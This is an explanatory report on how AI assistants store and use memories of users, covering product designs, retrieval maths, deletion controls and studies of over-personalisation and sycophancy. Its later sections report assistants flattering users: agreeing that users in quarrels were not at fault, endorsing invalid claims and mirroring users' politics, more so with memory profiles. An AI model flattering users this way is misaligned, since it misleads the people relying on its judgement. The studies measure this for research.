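# Persistent memory in AI assistants and relationships that outlast one conversation

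## How AI assistants remember users between conversations

An AI assistant is a chat program built around a large language model, which produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how it continues. Widely used examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Early versions started nearly every conversation without information from previous ones, so a user who explained a project on Monday had to explain it again on Tuesday. Since 2024 their developers have added persistent memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation into the next. An assistant can now build up a record of a user's work, plans and tastes over months or years.

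A session is one conversation with an assistant, and its transcript is the full text. The history of a user and an assistant is all their sessions in order. (In product menus, "chat history" is used more loosely, often for a setting that lets the assistant draw on old chats.) Cross-session memory is information that the software keeps from earlier sessions and supplies to the model in later ones. This report calls this "remembering" for convenience, without implying that assistants experience recollection as people do.

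### Why the memory sits outside the model

A language model's response to a text depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Chatting with the model doesn't change these weights, and the same model may answer thousands of other people during one user's conversation. Researchers have built systems that adjust their weights during use, but none of the four developers describes its memory feature this way. Instead, they describe software that gives stored information back to the model.

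Within a session this takes no special machinery. The model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which engineers measure in tokens (words or fragments of words). With each new message the software feeds the model the transcript so far, so the thirtieth answer can draw on the third question. When a new session opens, the window contains only what the software puts there. In symbols, the model draws its answer y from the distribution

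p_θ(y | I, M, T)

where θ stands for the weights, I for the developer's general instructions, M for whatever stored information about the user the software has supplied, and T for the transcript of the current session up to the latest message. Two users of the same model who type the same words can get quite different answers because M differs between them, while θ is the same for both.

The simplest way to fill M would be to paste in the entire history, but a heavy user's history will not fit. Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's technical description of its personalised assistant, that Gemini 3 has a context window of one million tokens and that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed it by orders of magnitude. Google calls choosing and condensing the right pieces "context packing".

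Conversations can still change a model's weights through later training. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Business, enterprise and education workspaces are exempt by default. This training changes a model for all its users and is not how ChatGPT tailors an answer to one user's trip in July. The setting is also separate from the one that controls memory.

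### From a remark to an answer

OpenAI uses the July trip as an example throughout *Dreaming*, its June 2026 announcement of a rebuilt memory system. The example is useful because the stored fact has to change once the traveller comes home.

Memory begins with extraction. When a user asks the assistant to remember a trip to Singapore in July, some process has to pick that fact out of the transcript and drop the talk around it. ChatGPT's first memory feature did this during the conversation, usually after a strong cue such as the word "remember". Later versions also pick up details that nobody asked them to keep. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT had learned from earlier travel chats that the user was interested in wildlife photography, needed hotels with strong air conditioning and preferred a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. Extraction can introduce errors before the software stores anything, because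 it may treat a passing remark as a lasting fact. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* reports a mild case in which the profile mixed up the reviewer's real interests with experiments the reviewer had run in Gemini.

The extracted fact then goes into a store attached to the user's account. It may be a line in a list, a sentence in a prose profile or part of a short file on one topic. Some designs keep the old transcripts and search them. The store is ordinary data. Microsoft, for example, keeps the memories of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant, in a hidden folder of the user's Exchange mailbox, under the same security policies as the mail.

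Memories are hard to keep up to date because they can become false without being edited. For example, "The user is going to Singapore in July" is no longer true in August. If a user asks for somewhere to eat in Singapore tonight, the software can infer the user's location for a few days at most. OpenAI reports that its current system revises such entries automatically, from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", but it has not published the procedure. Any such procedure needs the date of the event, including the year, and something that triggers a check after that date. Microsoft says Copilot also merges related memories and updates outdated ones. Updating does not always work in practice. Venkatachary lists mixed-up timelines among Gemini's known faults, such as treating a future application deadline as past.

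Two months before the trip, the user opens a new session and asks for help with a few free days after the work in Singapore. Retrieval is the search for whatever in the store bears on that request. A standard technique is similarity search. An embedding model, separate from the one that writes the answers, turns each stored item into a vector (a list of numbers) and does the same with the new message. Its training gives texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. For a query vector q and a memory vector m, the cosine similarity is

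cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

that is, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The software ranks the stored items by this score and passes on the k highest, where k is a number the developer chooses.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the request has the vector q = (2, 1, 0) and the store holds four items with made-up vectors.

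| Stored item | Vector m | cos(q, m) | In the top 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to Singapore for work in July | (3, 0, 1) | 0.85 | yes |
| Enjoys wildlife photography | (1, 2, 0) | 0.80 | yes |
| Needs hotels with strong air conditioning | (1, 1, 2) | 0.55 | no |
| Writes software in Python | (0, 1, 3) | 0.14 | no |

For the first row, the calculation is (2×3 + 1×0 + 0×1) / (√5 × √10) = 6 / 7.07, or about 0.85. With k = 2, the model receives the notes about the trip and the photography but not the one about air conditioning, which a hotel recommendation would depend on. Raising k to 3 would include it, but in a store of several hundred items, a high k also retrieves many irrelevant ones. The formula also doesn't account for time. In August, the note about "going to Singapore in July" would score as high against a question about Singapore as it did in May, so a good search cannot make up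 for a failure to update the note.

Companies have only partly disclosed how closely their products follow this textbook scheme. Venkatachary names dense retrieval, the usual term for search with such vectors, as one part of Google's system. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude searches old chats using retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching text from a store and giving it to the model before it answers. Anthropic does not explain there how the search scores its results. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT searches the history for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response, not every time.

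The search results then go into the context window, alongside the developer's instructions and the user's message. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* compares this to custom instructions, the standing guidance that a user can write in the settings, because relevant information from past conversations may be added to a new one in the same way. Software can also add a memory profile, a stored summary of the user, to a session's context without searching. A search can miss a relevant fact, as in the table above, while a profile can lead the assistant to apply a fact to an unrelated request.

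The model then writes its answer, and OpenAI prints two versions side by side, one written without memory and one with it. The three-day plan without memory covers the Merlion, a large hawker centre, the old quarters and perhaps the beaches of Sentosa. The version with memory gives a full day to the Mandai wildlife parks, schedules outdoor walks for the early morning and requires air conditioning in any hotel. It also advises against hawker centres at busy times because the user dislikes cramped seating when dining alone. The request does not mention seating, and that detail came from the memory. A reader who had only this transcript could see the detail's effect but could not check whether the user had ever said it.

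In another pair of answers, the user has returned home and asks for takeaway food that is still available tonight. With a stale memory, ChatGPT places the user in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning, and lists 24-hour outlets there. With an updated memory, it suggests restaurants near the user's home in California. OpenAI chose these demonstrations for an announcement, so they show what the system can do when it works well. The test scores below address how often that happens.

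### Saved notes, memory synthesis and search

Developers use three main designs, and ChatGPT has publicly gone through the first two. The first, called saved memories, is a list of notes. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test with a small portion of users on 13 February 2024, and the company dates the full launch to April of that year. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or, in the announcement's words, let it "pick up details itself". From September 2024, a notice told users when the list had changed. In 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's automatic note-taking had depended on strong cues, and that using the feature could feel like talking to someone who had taken a few notes and forgotten the rest.

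Anyone can read a list of notes. Each entry records something specific, and the user can delete it. But as OpenAI notes, the list misses much that would be useful, because people do not usually state their preferences to an assistant, and its entries go out of date.

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as its saved notes, at first only for paying users. Free users received a lighter version that June, which OpenAI said provided short-term continuity across conversations, while the subscribers' version provided longer-term understanding. Both relied on memory synthesis, a background process that reads past chats and rewrites what the system stores about a user. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming". For a year it supplemented the saved notes because, according to OpenAI, it was never good enough to work alone.

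OpenAI's June 2026 system, called Dreaming V3, is meant to stand alone. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a prose profile, with sections such as work, hobbies and travel, that the software draws from conversations and updates without being asked. Cost had been one obstacle to offering this synthesis to free users, but OpenAI says it cut the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth, which made it practical.

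Synthesised memory is somewhat less clear than the list. An entry may be something the system inferred from several chats and the user never stated, and the system may later revise it without notice. OpenAI advises using saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, because details from past chats can change as the system updates what seems most helpful to retain. This advice is sensible for something like a vegetarian diet, but it also means that users cannot rely on synthesised memory to keep any particular fact.

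The third design keeps the original transcripts and searches them when a question calls for it. A search can return the user's own words with a link to the chat they came from, which a synthesised profile cannot do. But the assistant can miss relevant information if nothing triggers a search, for example when the user asks for a restaurant and the assistant doesn't check their old travel chats. The same weakness matters when an assistant has promised to do something later. Searching a set of memory files is a middle option, because the files are condensed like a profile but kept separate, so the software can fetch one without the rest.

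### Claude, Gemini and Copilot

Anthropic has moved in a different direction from OpenAI. Claude's older memory was also a synthesis, a summary of the user's chats that was refreshed every 24 hours and supplied to each new conversation outside a project. A small number of business customers still have that version. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, announced a replacement in which Claude adds to a set of short topic files during the chat instead of summarising conversations after they end. If the user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next session can start from the new date, whereas the old version could lag by up to a day.

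Claude uses the same memory in ordinary chats and in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. Projects have their own memory, which the user can isolate. Subscribers can also have Claude search old chats, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, a request from the model to other software. Memory is on by default for individual users, but Claude leaves topics such as health, religion and politics out of it unless the user opts in. Anthropic also lists information that Claude never saves, even on request, including government identity numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

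Google's design draws most widely on data from outside the chats. Its oldest part is a list of things the user has explicitly told Gemini to remember. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car". Another setting, which was on by default when Google introduced it, lets Gemini learn from past conversations. Since January 2026, a feature called Personal Intelligence has also let Gemini use data from Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search if the user connects them. When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini searches their email for the booking, looks up past restaurant reservations and combines the results. Google says that Gemini determines from each prompt whether any of this context would help.

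ChatGPT's memory of the Singapore trip would come mainly from what the user has said in chats, although OpenAI now also lists connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources of memory. Gemini could find the trip in a flight confirmation without the user ever mentioning it. It could also mistake a cancelled trip for one that happened because, as Venkatachary admits, the model often treats a confirmation email as proof that the event took place.

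Microsoft uses the Copilot name for both a workplace product and a consumer app. The workplace product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, combines custom instructions, saved memories and details inferred from chat history. Microsoft (2025) announced the addition of chat history to administrators as a change in how Copilot processes existing customer data. A "Memory updated" notice tells the user when Copilot has saved something. In the consumer app, which Microsoft replaced on 18 August 2026, Copilot keeps details such as communication style, goals and recurring tasks. Microsoft states that personalised advertisements in the consumer Copilot may also draw on chat history and saved memories, which users can turn off with a separate switch.

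All four companies let users save facts deliberately, and their assistants now also learn from ordinary conversation. The companies differ in how much of the stored memory users can read and in what other information the assistant may consult. These descriptions come from the developers, and outsiders can confirm the menus and visible behaviour far more easily than the underlying processes.

### OpenAI's three tests

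Of the four, only OpenAI reports scores for several versions of its memory in the material discussed here. It ran three internal tests on the paid versions of ChatGPT. The first uses prompts that the model can answer well only by recalling a fact about the user, such as which camera they own, and credits answers that use the fact correctly. The second checks whether answers respect a known preference, for example whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. The third uses prompts whose right answer changes over time, as with the takeaway after the trip.

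OpenAI's announcement presents the results in charts. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports the figures for 2025 and 2026, and The Decoder adds two for 2024.

| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first "dreaming" | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Preference adherence | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
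| Accuracy as time passes | not reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Accuracy over time, the weakness the new system was built to address, improved the most from 2025 to 2026, by 22.9 percentage points. On OpenAI's own prompts, the 2026 system still missed the relevant fact about one time in six and got preferences wrong more than one time in four. A user who states a dietary restriction once and relies on it in every later session can expect roughly the accuracy shown in the middle row.

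The figures are best treated as rough, because OpenAI wrote and ran the tests itself and did not publish the prompts others would need to repeat them. The announcement also omits the number of prompts, the length of the histories behind them, and whether the same language model answered in all three columns. If a stronger model produced the 2026 answers, some of the improvement came from the model rather than the memory. Because the 2024 version was so crude, I expect an independent test would also find an improvement, but not necessarily one of the same size.

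The tests' omissions matter more for long relationships. As OpenAI describes them, the tests score single answers to prompts for which some memory is relevant. A system could do well on all three and still bring up memories in conversations where they are irrelevant. The scores also don't measure whether a profile is accurate as a whole, since an invented entry affects them only if a prompt involves it. And nobody in these tests uses the assistant for six months. The tests measure whether stored information reaches an answer, which is necessary for trust and kept promises over a long relationship but far from sufficient.

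### What users can see, correct and delete

Each of these products lets users see some of what it has stored. ChatGPT has a memory summary, which users can correct by typing a correction or by highlighting a passage and correcting it. A "Sources" list beneath some answers shows the past chats, saved memories or files that contributed. The list launched with the model GPT-5.5 Instant, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Claude's memory settings list the topic files, each of which the user can open, edit or delete. Gemini gained a comparable page in November 2026, according to WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026). The page groups its entries under headings such as relationships, work and travel, and shows when each entry was added or changed. For now, it is available to paying users in the United States, according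 to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*.

The summary a user can see does not show everything the assistant can draw on. OpenAI says the ChatGPT summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it, or derived from sources that it does not display individually. The Sources list may also not show every factor behind an answer. Anthropic says Claude's topic list contains everything Claude remembers. This may well be true of the memory files, but for a subscriber with chat search on, Claude can also reach the text of old conversations, which the list does not reproduce. Gemini's summary likewise condenses information from past chats and connected apps.

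This mattered less for the older kind of memory. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* notes that a user can spot and delete a wrong fact in seconds, whereas a wrong assumption the system has drawn by itself is much harder to notice and may affect many answers. Some layers of memory may also be inaccessible from any settings page. In *AI memory explained*, Kumari quotes Sriram Subramanya, who heads Integra Software Services, as saying that consumer products often keep embeddings and logs out of sight and that it is difficult to verify that a deletion has reached every layer. His remark is an informed opinion about the industry, not an audit of any one product, but no developer's page discussed here gives users a way to check.

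People are most likely to make mistakes when deleting information, because a memory and the conversation it came from are usually separate records. If the traveller wants to erase every trace of the Singapore trip, the steps depend on the product.

| Assistant | If the user deletes only the chat | What full removal takes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A separate saved memory of the trip can remain | Delete the saved memory, the chat, the summary entry and any file or app content that mentions the trip |
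| Claude | Memory entries made from the chat remain | Delete the chat and the entries in the memory settings |
| Gemini | The trip may still be in a connected app such as Gmail | Delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved memories remain; inferred details go within seven days once all chats containing them are gone | Delete the chats and the saved memory |

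TechRadar points out that removing an entry from Gemini's summary does not delete the conversation it came from. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references to the information but leaves the source in place. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, and Google warns that changes to data in a connected app may take days to affect Gemini.

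Turning memory off in ChatGPT leaves old chats in place, and the system may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Turning off the narrower chat history setting schedules information derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Claude users can pause memory, which keeps existing memory but stops Claude from using it, or reset it, which deletes it permanently. Gemini users can turn personalisation off for one chat, but that chat may still inform answers in others unless it is a temporary chat. ChatGPT also has temporary chats, and Claude's equivalent is the incognito chat. OpenAI says limited uses of context for safety continue in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is off.

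In a workplace, people other than the user may have access to an assistant's memories of that user. Microsoft lets administrators delete employees' saved and inferred Copilot memories and search them with its legal-discovery tools. A company's chat retention rules do not apply to memory. Anthropic says that the owners of an organisation's account cannot view a member's individual memories, although data exports include memory entries.

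### Preference training and reward

Memory determines what information the model has about a user. How the model uses that information depends on its weights, and therefore on its training. For example, training affects whether the model flatters a traveller's plans or points out that July is a poor month for long walks.

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then adjust it so that its continuations make good answers, and much of this second stage is preference training: adjusting a model towards the responses that people, or other models acting as judges, rate higher. In the basic form, the model produces two responses, A and B, to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second model that assigns a number r to any response. A common assumption links the numbers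 to the choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. If A scores one point higher, the chance that the rater prefers A is about 73 per cent. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The score then serves as the reward, the number that training tries to raise. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the weights directly from the pairs. Rewards can also come from other sources, such as a program that checks whether code runs. The word "reward" doesn't imply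 that the model enjoys anything. A test score becomes a reward only if a training procedure uses it to change the weights. When OpenAI marks ChatGPT's answers in a memory test, for example, the mark by itself leaves the weights as they were.

The reward can reflect only the information available to the rater or the checking program. A rater who sees the two Singapore itineraries and the user's known tastes will probably prefer the tailored one. But the rater chooses in May, and no one learns until July whether the hotel room was cool enough to sleep in or whether the traveller would ask the same assistant again, so the comparison can't account for either.

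## How stored memories change the assistant's answers

For every answer, an assistant with memory must decide whether to use a stored fact and how much that fact should change the answer. If a traveller has a trip to Singapore on file and asks for help with a tax return, the trip is irrelevant. If the same traveller asks whether a five-hour walk at midday in July is a good idea, a stored interest in wildlife photography is a reason to suggest a route through a nature reserve, but it has no bearing on how hot the walk will be. The search software and the model make both decisions before the user sees anything, so the answer rarely shows which decision was wrong.

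### Facts that turn up where they don't belong

Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer and part-time city councillor in Utah, had told his chatbot that he had a wife and three children. When the couple separated, he had to tell the chatbot, or it would have included his wife in a trip he was planning. According to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, the divorce then kept coming up. When he asked for help with his schedule, the chatbot suggested that the divorce might be stretching him thin. When he complained about a frustrating day at work, it attributed his stress to the divorce. He told it he hadn't wanted its views on the divorce at every chance, and he says it "wouldn't let go of it".

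Researchers call this over-personalisation, which means using personal information in an answer that doesn't call for it, or using more of it than the answer needs. It happened in Del Rosario's case even though the stored fact was true, recent and about him, and the trip planner needed it.

In other cases the problem starts with the stored memories themselves. Hindustan Times gives the example of a user who mentions marathon training, tears a knee ligament months later and never tells the chatbot, which keeps suggesting meals for a very active person. A parent who asks about a child's ADHD symptoms may later get productivity advice for attention problems the parent doesn't have. Google has described a similar hypothetical case, in which its system infers that a user loves golf from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course, when he only went there for his son. On a shared account, one person's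 work on a résumé can show up in an answer to someone else.

Each cause needs a different remedy. Better updating would help the runner, and recording whose symptoms they were would help the parent. Neither would have helped Del Rosario, and if he had deleted the memory of his divorce, the chatbot would have included his wife in the travel plans again. He started using separate chatbots for separate parts of his life, with an anonymous mode for anything sensitive, though he still likes it when the chatbot remembers that his children need car seats.

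### OP-Bench

To measure how often this happens, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) built *OP-Bench*, a test of 1,700 questions based on the histories of 20 users in LoCoMo, a collection of long dialogues. The test covers three kinds of failure. Irrelevance questions check whether personal details intrude, for example when someone who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Some of these are designed to look related to the user's interests without being about them. Repetition questions check whether the model gives near-identical answers to different questions on one theme. Sycophancy questions invite the model to accept a false fact, take the user's side in a dilemma, or confirm a memory that the researchers made up.

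The researchers tested six models, each without memory and with each of four memory systems. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 100, where higher is better. RAG is plain search over past dialogue, and the other three systems process what they store more heavily.

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Bait questions | Variety of answers | Rejecting false memories | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
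| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 68.5 | 83.1 |
| RAG | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 26.8 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 23.4 | 41.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 22.3 | 40.5 |

Across all six models, adding memory cut the overall score by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. Part of this drop is built into the test, because a model with no memory can't bring a user's hobbies into a question about web protocols, and so it scores 99.9 without using any judgement. Comparing the memory systems with each other is more informative. On LoCoMo's own test of recall, also with GPT-4o-mini, MEMOS scored 77.9, MemU 56.8 and RAG, a simple search, 48.7. The two systems that remembered most also over-personalised more than RAG did. Mem0 is an exception, with a recall score of only 6.1 and a poor result here too.

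Hu and colleagues trace the problem to two stages. The memory systems returned a substantial number of entries even when the question had nothing to do with the user. A search that always passes on the k best matches will do this by construction, since some items rank highest even in a store where none is relevant. A minimum similarity score would help with the web-protocol question but not with the bait, because there the memories that MemU retrieved had an average similarity of around 80 per cent to the question. Once the memories were in the context window, the models gave them more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjustment for length. (Attention here is a measured quantity, the weight a model places on each token as it writes.)

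The researchers then tried five existing methods that filter or compress memories between the search and the answer. Some raised the OP-Bench score by up to 20 per cent but lowered recall scores by up to 8.5 per cent. The methods that left recall intact raised the OP-Bench score by at most 6.7 per cent. So for now, a developer who reduces over-personalisation should expect to lose some useful personalisation too. The test has limits: language models wrote its questions, each question gets a single reply, and none of the memory systems tested is the one used in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot.

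### Relevant, accurate and badly timed

A memory can be relevant and still be unwelcome. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One had asked for something iced to cool down and got a reminder of a stored preference against cold drinks. Another was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days before. The same people also complained when information they had deliberately supplied never shaped a later reply. Eight interviews can't show how common these complaints are, but they do show that it would be wrong to instruct an assistant to use less memory.

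The researchers used the interviews to write a prompt called Reconsider. For each stored item, the model has to check whether the item is still valid, whether the user has permitted this use, whether it adds anything, whether this is the right time to use it, and how much can be inferred from it. The model then ignores the item, lets it shape the answer silently, mentions it, or asks the user first. In Del Rosario's case, the model would ignore the divorce in a chat about work and silently leave his wife out of the holiday booking. Mentioning the divorce would make sense if he asked what had changed in his life that year.

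To test the prompt, Guo and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios and had five models answer each one twice, once with Reconsider and once with brief ordinary instructions. Two language models then compared the 400 pairs of answers without labels showing which prompt produced each answer. Across all pairs, Reconsider's win rate was 15 percentage points higher than its loss rate according to one judge and 23 points higher according to the other.

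One scenario shows what the judges liked. A user who had been unable to sleep before an exam wrote that it had gone well and asked for ideas for a relaxing evening. The ordinary answer suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and fear of failing, which brought both back into the conversation. The Reconsider answer suggested a meal, a film or a walk. In another scenario, the prompt backfired. A user said that "that thing" was frustrating them, and the model declined to guess what it was, even though it had two likely candidates on record.

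This is weak evidence that the prompt works. No human rated the answers, and the judges agreed on only 220 of the 400 pairs. For the GPT and Claude models, the results were too uncertain to show a benefit. When the researchers retested two of the models with a control prompt that kept the general advice on conversation but dropped the rules about memory, the full prompt's advantage shrank to between 5 and 8 points. The four ways of handling a memory are still useful because they separate choices that an on-off switch combines. For example, a user may be happy for the assistant to store and use a fact but not want it mentioned.

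An assistant's silence can also do harm, most of all after a crisis. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated users, so that no one was exposed to harm. They based the simulated users on chatbot histories donated by 22 people, with a median of 364 sessions each, and had them hold 60 sessions with a memory-equipped assistant. In two of the three versions of each run, the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or acute anxiety at the halfway point. The user later returned to the subject in one of those versions and never did in the other. The study ran 14,256 simulations in all. Working with three mental health professionals, the researchers judged whether advice was premature, such as urging long-term plans on someone who still needed immediate help, or lagged behind a user who was ready to move on.

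After a crisis, 7.4 per cent of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3 per cent in calm stretches of the same conversations. Openly unproductive behaviour appeared in 1.8 per cent of sessions. The assistant much more often left something out, most commonly a follow-up or a plan for next steps. When the user never returned to the crisis, support that the clinicians expected was missing from later sessions in 59 per cent of cases involving suicidal thoughts, 61 per cent involving self-harm and 83 per cent involving anxiety. When the user did return to it, the figures were 31, 38 and 67 per cent.

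These results partly conflict with the interviews. Under the clinicians' standard, a missing follow-up is a failure, but the woman at karaoke got a follow-up and resented it. A suicidal crisis calls for a different response than a bad mood, and Min and colleagues themselves warn that an unprompted check-in could become an unwanted reminder. An assistant would need to take into account how serious the earlier episode was and what the user had asked for since. The simulations can't show how much of the problem comes from memory, because every run used the same assistant, Google's Gemma 4-31B model with a purpose-built memory, and none tested it without that memory. They do show that an assistant can have a crisis on record and still fail to act on it.

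### Comparing answers with and without memory

To find out how far memory changes an answer, a researcher can give the same model the same request twice, once with the stored information and once without it. In the earlier notation (I for instructions, M for memory, T for transcript), and with ∅ for an empty memory, the effect on agreement is

Δ = P(agree | I, M, T) − P(agree | I, ∅, T)

that is, the chance that the model agrees with the user when it has the memory, minus the chance that it agrees when it doesn't. Answers to the same request vary, so a single pair proves little and the researcher has to generate many.

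Take the traveller who asks whether a five-hour walk at midday in July is sensible. The following numbers are invented. Out of 200 answers written with memory, 124 endorse the plan, a share of 0.62. Out of 200 written without it, 88 do, a share of 0.44. The difference is 0.62 − 0.44 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. With samples of this size the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 200) ≈ 0.10

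so the real effect probably lies somewhere between 8 and 28 points.

Any extra text in the context window might shift the answers, so a careful experiment adds another arm with irrelevant text of the same length. The formula also counts all agreement alike. Some of the added endorsements may be sound if the memory records that the user has lived in Bangkok for years and walks such distances every week, but if it records only that the user is proud of the itinerary, they are sycophancy, which means agreeing when good judgement calls for a different response.

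### Real chat histories and the question "Was I wrong?"

AI assistants can be sycophantic without memory. OpenAI had to withdraw an over-flattering version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and most tests for sycophancy use a single prompt with no history. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied how real conversation histories affect it. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot provided for the study whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. They sent 90 messages each on average, on about ten different days. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation.

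The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was at fault. In all ten, the readers had blamed the person asking. Each prompt ended with some form of "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as agreement sycophancy only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the answers, and on a sample of 300 it matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5 per cent of the time.

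Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat log, and with a memory profile that a language model condensed from the log. The table shows the changes in percentage points, as estimated by a regression.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the full chat log | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
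| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro went from usually finding fault with the user to usually finding none. The share of GPT 4.1 Mini's answers that found no fault rose less, but it started at 73 per cent and so could rise by at most 27 points.

The profile is the condition closest to what commercial assistants give the model, and for three of the five models it had a far larger effect than the raw chat logs it came from. However, Jain and colleagues supplied the profile through a prompt that told the model to personalise, and the logs came with no such instruction. They suggest that the instruction may matter more than the facts in the profile. If so, developers could reduce the effect by changing a sentence in the prompt, without changing the memory.

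The researchers also tested irrelevant text, made up of unconnected chats about facts and writing tasks. It raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The students' own logs raised it by about as much in the first two models, so the logs may have had an effect mainly because they were long. Length doesn't explain the 45-point increase from Gemini's profiles, which were much shorter.

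GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout were exceptions. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of user context, so a model can apparently receive a user's history without becoming more flattering, at least in this test. Llama 4 Scout reversed the usual order and responded to the logs but not to the profiles. Jain and colleagues suggest that it may be bad at building profiles. Its figures are also the least reliable of the five, because the researchers had to leave out the 38 per cent of students' logs with which it produced gibberish.

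The same experiment also tested for a subtler form of the problem called perspective sycophancy, in which a model reflects the user's viewpoint too closely, for instance by explaining a political issue the way the user's own side would. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's chat log. The students rated from 1 to 4 how close each explanation came to their own views. On average, having the log made no significant difference. The ratings depended instead on whether the model could infer the student's politics from the log. When students judged the model's guess very accurate, they rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it could infer nothing.

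The two kinds of sycophancy therefore seem to arise differently. Agreement on personal conflicts rose in some models whatever the context contained, while political mirroring rose only when the context revealed the user's politics. A person's politics may take months to emerge from requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets, so I expect perspective sycophancy to grow with the length of a history, though two weeks is too short to tell. The researchers also had to build their own memory profiles, because the companies don't offer their memory features through the programming interfaces that such experiments use.

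### Whose profile it is

If a profile makes a model more agreeable, the cause could be its details about the user or simply the presence of a personal description. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), separated these explanations by testing 14 models with no profile, the user's profile or someone else's. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people, each designed to elicit agreement. They labelled the claims in advance as invalid, contested or impossible to verify so that they could count only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses or fails to challenge a claim it should have corrected.

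A matching one-paragraph profile, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Somebody else's profile had little effect. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When about 32,000 tokens of questions and answers on science and coding separated the profile from the message, the combined effect fell to 2.42 points. In a product that places the profile at the start of each session, the first few answers may be the most affected.

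Without any profile, a long earlier conversation about personal matters still raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the conversation belonged to a different invented person. The same length of technical material lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that social content matters as well as a matching identity, so safeguards aimed only at the profile would miss part of the effect. They describe their experiment as a stress test. It shows how sensitive the models are to explicit, tidy profiles, whereas real memories are patchier.

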